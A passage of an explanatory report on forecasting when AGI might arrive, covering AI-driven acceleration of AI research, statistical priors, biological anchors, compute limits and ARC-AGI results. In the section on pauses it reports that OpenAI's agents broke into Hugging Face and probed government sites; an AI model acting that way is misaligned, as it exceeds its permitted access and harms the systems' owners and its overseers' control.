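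The choice of tasks is harder to correct. Test designers need answers that a program can check, because they have to score thousands of attempts. Developers need such answers too for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for each correct solution. So the work that is easiest to test is also the easiest to train for. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

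### AI's part in AI research

Designing an AI evaluation is part of AI research, and progress in AI research could affect progress in all other areas. If AI systems do some of this research, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of it, which brings forward the model after that. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it is the main reason some people expect the measured trends to get steeper.

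AI companies report that AI is doing more of their research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies sell the systems they are rating, and they decide what counts as leading or as a research task. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Writing 80% of the code doesn't make research five times faster, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

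The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though it calls that share very uncertain. Taken literally, these numbers mean AI has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic by about 70%.

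METR reached its own conclusions, but outsiders can't check them properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

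The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the assessment, lists METR's caveats, including that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of the change. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, which he takes as a sign that outsiders are seeing outdated information. The public record so far shows no such jump, since the ECI has climbed at a nearly constant rate for two years.

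Even if the pace of progress really doubled, that wouldn't prove that the process sustains itself. For that, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, most of the individual gain doesn't carry over to the company's overall pace.

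METR has tested research ability more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work, by METR's rough estimate. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%, and older models made no improvement that held up when checked. People could still make large improvements more cheaply. However, the AI systems started from a program that volunteers had already optimised heavily, and newer models may do better.

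### How a feedback loop would change the dates

The seven doublings from 16 hours to a work-year would take 28 months at four months each. If AI help made each doubling 10% quicker than the last, they would take 21 months. If each took 10% longer than the last, because the remaining problems are harder, they would take 38. If the 10% speed-up continued indefinitely, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 40 months. That is impossible, so something would have to interrupt the process, but the horizon might grow enormously before then.

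In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, wrote a paper about this prospect, so the concern extends beyond people who sell AI. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). The four-month trend reaches a work-year at about the same time, but both dates come from the same kind of trend line and have the same weaknesses.

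Opinion was more cautious a year earlier, when METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters in 2025. It asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median estimate to 18%, but the experts barely changed theirs. So the experts didn't think that ability would be enough to cause a threefold acceleration, though they thought such an acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

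Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems get very good at coding and then at AI research. They disagreed about what follows, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

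Several things could stop the loop or keep it weak. Good ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Large experiments need a lot of computing time, so a shortage of chips or electricity would hold back even a very capable automated researcher. Choosing a research direction may also remain a human job for a long time, because it can take years to learn whether a choice was right, so there is little data to train a model on. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and says it isn't confident.

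People could also slow the work deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If the seven-month trend otherwise held, a pause would have to last more than 35 years to delay a 2,000-hour horizon until after 2066.

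## Models that calculate an arrival date

METR's trend can be extended to estimate when AI will complete tasks of a given length, but nobody knows which length corresponds to human-level AI. Several researchers have built models that add such an assumption and calculate a date for AGI. Their assumptions are numerical, so anyone can change one and see how far the date moves. The estimated chance of AGI ranges from under 1% by 2043 to 50% by about 2030, and one or two inputs usually cause most of the difference.

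### Seventy years without success

The simplest model uses only the fact that people have tried to build AGI since 1956, the usual date for the start of the field, and have not succeeded. It applies a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to calculate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Before the first trial, Laplace's rule makes every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of *p* less credible. Averaging over all the values of *p* gives the chance that the next *m* years will also fail:

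∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

There are 70 failures by the end of 2026. The chance of another 40 is 71/111, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance of AGI by 2066. The chance of another 100 is 71/171, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance by 2126.

These figures are too high because the rule starts with an implausibly high chance of success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that it would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

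Davidson uses the same method but lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance that the next *m* years all fail is (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. The table applies the formula to 70 years of failure.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | By 2066 | By 2126 |
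|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 36% | 58% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 19% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 10% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 9% |

The results now depend on the values in the first column, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other hard projects. He listed 11 major successes in science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and estimated a chance of about 1 in 300 after allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out. Well-known mathematical conjectures have had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though he doubts that they resemble AGI much. Inventions that transform all of working life are so rare that the chance should be below 1 in 130. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value, and considers all of these arguments fairly weak.

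The formula also implies that decades without AGI should lower a forecaster's estimate only slightly. Someone who began with a chance of 1 in 300 should now put next year's chance at 1 in 370. So the failed promises of the 1950s and 1960s are weak evidence that AGI is centuries away, though they are a good reason to distrust the people who made them. A forecaster who uses this model and gives AGI less than a 4% chance by 2066 must have thought, before any research began, that it would probably take more than a thousand years.

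### Counting research and computing power instead of years

AI research in 1960 involved a few dozen people and very slow computers, so it seems wrong to count a year of it the same as a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, or alternatively as a 1% increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both definitions assume that the effort AGI needs is uncertain by many powers of ten, so that each doubling of effort is about as likely to succeed as the one before.

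The number of AI papers published each year had grown by 11.4% a year for two decades, compared with 4.3% a year for American research as a whole. Counting trials by researchers instead of calendar years therefore raised the estimated chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting them by compute raised it to 15%, because compute grows much faster than the number of researchers. In Davidson's more aggressive case, where the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 billion, the 16 years after 2020 contain more than a third as many trials as the 64 years before.

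He then mixed the versions, giving 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Versions that gave early success a high probability lose weight as the years pass without AGI. The mixture gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, called the approach useless because it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at AGI. The objection is right about history, since nobody made one clear attempt a year from 1956 onwards. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability curve over how much effort AGI will need, and that the curve can be reasonable even if the trials are fictional. He also tested a version in which researchers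 must complete several steps in order. This version gave much lower probabilities of AGI in the early decades, but after that the two versions' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other.

A worse problem for anyone using the figures now is that they leave out what AI systems can do. They represent what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI had not arrived. That person wouldn't know that language models exist. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be adjusted up or down using other evidence. In 2021 he thought that evidence should lower the chance for the next few years, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The systems of late 2026 are much nearer, so 20% by 2100 is better read as an estimate made before considering what AI systems can do.

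### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute AGI would need. She based her estimates on biology, because the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and then calculated when a company could afford that much compute.

The first input is the speed of the brain. A separate report by Joe Carlsmith gave a median of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second to match what the brain does, without copying any particular brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at that speed growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her main estimates lie between these two. They assume a network about as capable as a brain, which needs more training if it must learn from tasks that take hours or years instead of seconds.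 She took a weighted average of all these estimates.

The second input is growth in effective compute, which depends on spending, chip prices and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the combined growth that Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cotra then calculated when affordable compute would reach the requirement, and got a date in the early 2050s.

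Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra predicted, about 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI figures cited by Astral Codex Ten. She was roughly right about spending and chip prices. Her big mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. They became three times as efficient each year.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Later work found that the rate varies about tenfold by task and is slow on easy tasks, including that image test, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements.

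The effect on the date is large because growth compounds. A trillionfold increase takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years at 10.7-fold. In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast to an even chance by about 2040. In 2023 Davidson published a successor to her model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran that model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates, the median moved to 2030.

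Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's 2020 forecast would have looked prophetic if one parameter had been correct. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that estimating how much compute AGI requires was always the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that later forecasters who praised her model discarded that part. Astral Codex Ten counters that the strange anchors cancel out, since keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the result.

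Neither side can settle this dispute yet. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, but agreement between forecasts doesn't show that they are right, and the compute AGI requires can't be checked until AGI exists. GPT-4 provides some evidence against the lowest anchor, because it used about 20 times as much compute as a human childhood and youth, on Carlsmith's figure, and was not AGI. There is no comparable test of the higher anchors.

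Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, based its estimate on text instead of biology. A language model's prediction error has a part that no model could remove, because people are not fully predictable, and a part that shrinks with more compute. The removable part measures how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If it is 0.001 units per word, the judge needs about 2,300 words to reach odds of ten to one, since the natural logarithm of ten is 2.3. Halving the removable error doubles the length of text the judge needs. The scaling curve, which relates error to compute, then gives the compute at which a model could write something as long as a research paper without the judge identifying it as a model's.

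Barnett and Besiroglu treated that amount as a rough upper limit, because a machine might do excellent research without writing exactly as people do. But their method extends the scaling curve far beyond the data, and a model that can imitate papers might still be unable to run the experiments in them. Developers have also changed how they train models since 2023, and much of the recent progress comes from rewarding models for correct answers. The prediction error doesn't measure this progress. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting models of this general kind, based on growth in compute, now have central dates in the 2030s.

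### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has the most detailed current model. The model first estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then estimates how quickly such a system would speed up AI research, and when this would produce an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That last milestone is close to LEAP's definition of AGI but requires more skill.

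The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) originally estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August 2026 the project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes those companies' programmers. Its modellers prefer uplift because they find it easier to estimate what uplift an automated coder would bring than what time horizon it would have.

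A simplified version uses three of Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates: uplift is now 2, the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

The present uplift is the least certain of these. Anthropic's staff estimated 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, and the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2030. Even a large error in the present uplift therefore changes the arrival date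 by only two years, as long as the gain keeps doubling.

All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Sarma and colleagues complain more generally that nobody independent has validated the models with the most influence on policy and investment, although other scientists routinely validate climate models.

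The forecasts have also moved a good deal in one year. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the team judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from 65% in its earlier grading.

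METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether the conclusions depend on the model's complexity by removing most of its parts. The simpler model still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That date depends most on how fast returns to research diminish and how slowly automation spreads from easy tasks to hard ones. The model is much less informative about what happens after that than its single date suggests, because METR estimates that AI software will be anywhere from 1,000 to 100 million times more efficient by 2035.

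For a forecast of 2066, the relevant output of these models is the probability they give to late dates. With the settings of Brendan Halstead, one of its builders, the AI Futures model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thinks this is overconfident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%. So even Halstead, one of the people most sympathetic to early dates, leaves a 20% chance that even coding won't be fully automated by January 2035. The published forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down.

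### Ten steps that must all succeed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached a very different answer in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* by asking what else has to happen. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they require companies to have deployed it at scale by 2043. This is a higher bar than HLMI, which only needs to be feasible. Sanders worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so the estimate does not come from people who dismiss the technology.

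They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
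| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five possible disruptions at the bottom together leave a 38% chance of an undisturbed run, so even without them the product would be only about 1%.

One objection is that any long list of steps produces a low probability. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a 35% chance of all succeeding, and a writer can always divide one step into two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection themselves and reply that they chose steps general enough to cover any route to AGI and adjusted each probability for a world in which the earlier steps had succeeded. In such a world, for example, people build chip factories and power stations much faster than they do now, but war and regulation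 are also more likely.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities is correct if each one is right, so one useful test is to look for an assumption that several of them share, such as the cost of running AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. They also estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve by a factor of 100 at most, so they give cheap AGI a probability of only 16%. If Carlsmith's figure is right, the gap in cost-efficiency disappears.

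If the cost step has a 90% chance, the product rises from 0.4% to 2.2%. But an AGI that needs less computation also needs fewer chips and less electricity, so the probability of the production step should rise too. Setting that step to 90% brings the product to 4.4%. One disputed fact about the brain therefore changes the result elevenfold, because it affects both steps. Three years of progress also make the estimates for the two software steps look too pessimistic. With 90% for the algorithms and 80% for fast learning, the product is 13%.

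The long chain does exaggerate the doubt, but even with generous figures, deployed AGI with comparably capable robots is unlikely by 2043, mostly because the ordinary obstacles of manufacturing and politics remain. This is a useful correction to models that stop at the invention of a capable enough program.

The argument is much weaker for the end of the century. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI is possible, and they expect the chance to be substantially higher after 2043. Several of their steps are hard only because of the deadline. A war that shuts the chip factories for ten years could easily prevent AGI by 2043, but to prevent it by 2126 the war would have to hold AI back for most of a century. Removing the five disruptions from the revised chain raises the probability from 13% to 35%, even without allowing more time for the other steps.

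### Why compute growth must slow

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since around 2010. Almost every model that predicts an early arrival date depends on this growth continuing for a few more years, but no model can be based on it continuing for 40 years.

The first limit is money. Suppose that the largest run costs $1 billion in 2026 and that a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. For compute to grow fivefold a year, spending must grow almost 3.6-fold a year. The largest run would cost about $160 billion in 2030, $2 trillion in 2032, and more than the annual output of the world economy in 2036. Companies have also been lengthening their training runs, but a run that lasted several years would be out of date before it finished.

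Chips and electricity also limit how fast compute can grow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It can increase production quickly for a while by using capacity that now serves phones, but after that it must build new factories, which takes years. If AI used 4% of American electricity, a tenfold increase would bring that to 40%, and power stations and transmission lines are slow to build. The supply of skilled researchers also can't double every couple of years for long, unless AI replaces them. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in compute will start slowing around 2029.

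Progress continues when growth slows, but the yearly chance of AGI probably peaks soon and then falls, if each increase in compute brings its own chance of success, as in Davidson's model. The table shows the size of this effect if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2030 and 50% a year after that. It uses two invented values, 5% and 15%, for the chance that each tenfold increase produces AGI.

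| Chance per tenfold increase | By 2030 | By 2066 | By 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 42% | 66% |
| 15% | 49% | 82% | 97% |

In the first row, the chance for a single year falls from about 5% to 0.9% when growth slows. More than half of the total chance by 2066 still comes after 2030, because there are many more slow years than fast ones. The last column is probably too high, since even 50% annual growth would multiply effective compute by about 10¹⁷ between 2030 and 2126.

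Under the same assumptions, effective compute would grow from GPT-3's level in 2020 to 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 2071. That is Cotra's most demanding anchor, her estimate of the computation performed over the whole of evolution. If AGI needs that much, it would arrive slightly more than 40 years from now, well within the 100-year horizon.

Real forecasts have a similar shape. In 2022, Cotra gave a 35% chance of arrival by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The chance added each year therefore drops from almost four percentage points between 2036 and 2040 to one in the 2040s. If arrival had not happened by 2040, these figures would imply only a 20% chance of it in the following decade. The AI Futures Project says its late dates are spread over many years because compute and the research workforce will be growing more slowly by then.

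There are good reasons to think the fall will be gentler than that. If AGI depends on a new idea, progress may depend on how many researchers are looking and how many experiments they can run, and both numbers can stay very high after they stop growing. Researchers would also have a stronger motive to look for new methods once the old one stopped producing gains. And AI that can do research might remove the shortage of researchers, though not the shortage of power stations. The argument for a steeper fall is strongest for people who think scaling accounts for nearly all progress, but they mostly expect AGI before the slowdown anyway.

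### Wars, slumps, regulation and pauses

None of the growth rates above accounts for a sudden interruption. The most obvious danger is a war over Taiwan, which could stop most production of advanced chips. Companies would still have the chips they had already installed, but replacing the factories would take years. A deep depression would reduce investment, and AI companies need more of it each year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that such a depression happens about once every 200 years and would have an even chance of delaying AGI past 2043.

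Governments could also deliberately stop development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give regulation a 30% chance of derailing AGI before 2043, the same as their figure for war, because people who see machines taking over their work will want governments to act. War and government action can also speed up development, since a government that fears losing a war may pay for AI that private investors would not.

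AI companies have already paused some of their own training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

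Each of these pauses covered only one company's work, while chip factories and rival developers carried on. The ones whose length is known lasted weeks. A company that pauses alone also falls behind its competitors, so a pause of several years would probably need government enforcement in both the United States and China.

Even then, the effect on a distant forecast could be small. In the example with a 5% chance per tenfold increase, a complete five-year halt starting in 2027 lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from 19% to zero, but lowers the chance by 2066 only from 42% to 39% if growth then resumes at its old rate. A disaster that destroyed the industry and the knowledge needed to rebuild it would have a much larger effect.

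## Why some researchers expect present methods to stay limited

Forecasts based on compute assume that more compute and better training will eventually produce human-level AI. Many researchers doubt this, including about three-quarters of those the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed in 2025. Critics point to things that people do easily and AI systems have done badly, such as learning from a few examples, remembering what they learn, handling physical objects and working reliably. AI has improved at some of these much faster than the critics expected.

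### Learning from a few examples

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that his field was wrong to measure intelligence by how skilled programs were, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited training data. A chess program that has practised on millions of games may be unbeatable at chess but unable to learn draughts, which a child can pick up in an afternoon. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its existing knowledge and some experience to learn new skills. A fair comparison of people and machines must therefore control for what each knew beforehand and how much each practised.

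He designed such a test, now called ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several grey shapes, and the second is the same except that the largest shape is red. Solving the tasks requires no language or schooling, only ideas people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Each task is unique, so memorising old answers should not help.

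For five years the test was very hard for AI. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little, and plain ones still do badly, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The first general-purpose models to do much better were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. In March 2025 the foundation released a harder version, with tasks that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored more than 90% on both versions.

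The foundation believes practice accounts for some of this. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The model had presumably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

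### One model, two scores

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. She has to discover what her actions do and what counts as winning, over several levels that get harder. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

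A model gets a high score only if it learns quickly. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. These are some of the results on games that the foundation keeps private, using its standard test software:

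| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra carries only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier conversation when it gets long.

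OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move, and that its oldest moves were dropped once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so ARC Prize's usual description that "humans can solve 100%" of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but that software made for the benchmark is not.

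The 37-point gap between Astra's scores therefore comes mostly from memory. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% when the software preserved its working state. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players can remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

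Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels when its working state was preserved. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games. People are still much cheaper, however. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The ratio is about 27 to 1, and LEAP's definition of AGI allows only 5 to 1.

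ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because ARC's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. If so, Astra's success and the earlier failures are both weaker evidence about general ability.

The foundation's paper makes a narrower claim that has held up better. It says reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, but adapt poorly elsewhere. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the claim, since software could check every step. A clear counterexample would be comparable success at work that no program can score, such as designing new evaluations of AI.

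### Learning on the job

A new employee learns over months what clients want and which procedures work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns in a conversation is lost afterward unless other software saves it as text and adds it to the model's later input.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure this weakness along with others. They define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. From a standard psychological theory of human abilities they took ten broad ones, each worth ten points:

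| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests of memory storage include retelling the gist of a story later and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. Neither model scored a point on these tests. The total score rose by 30 points in 29 months, but 23 of the 43 points still missing belong to three abilities that didn't improve at all. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the total will keep rising at the same rate, which would bring it to 100 in early 2029.

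Ten points may also be too little weight for memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone would call a system generally intelligent if it retained nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same data with geometric means, which multiply the scores before taking a root, so a single zero pulls the result close to zero however high the other scores are.

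Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away, according to Fortune (2025). Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that by an AI agent Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern you could hire. Memory matters a great deal by that standard, because an intern who forgot each day's lessons overnight would be no better after a year. Even so, if Karpathy's decade is roughly right, AGI will arrive about 30 years before 2066.

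The usual reply is that a model can keep notes. Reynolds considers this a way of faking persistence, but faking it may be enough for many jobs, and Astra's results show how much difference a better record can make. Those results cover only short tasks, though. Most of the games take a person a few minutes, while an employee builds up knowledge over years. Notes also preserve facts better than they preserve skills that take practice, such as playing the violin.

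Developers could instead update the parameters after each day's work, but new training tends to damage old abilities, and separate training for every customer would be expensive. Nobody has shown that either problem is insoluble. GPT-5's score of zero dates from 2025, so it does not measure the models of late 2026.

### Models of the physical world

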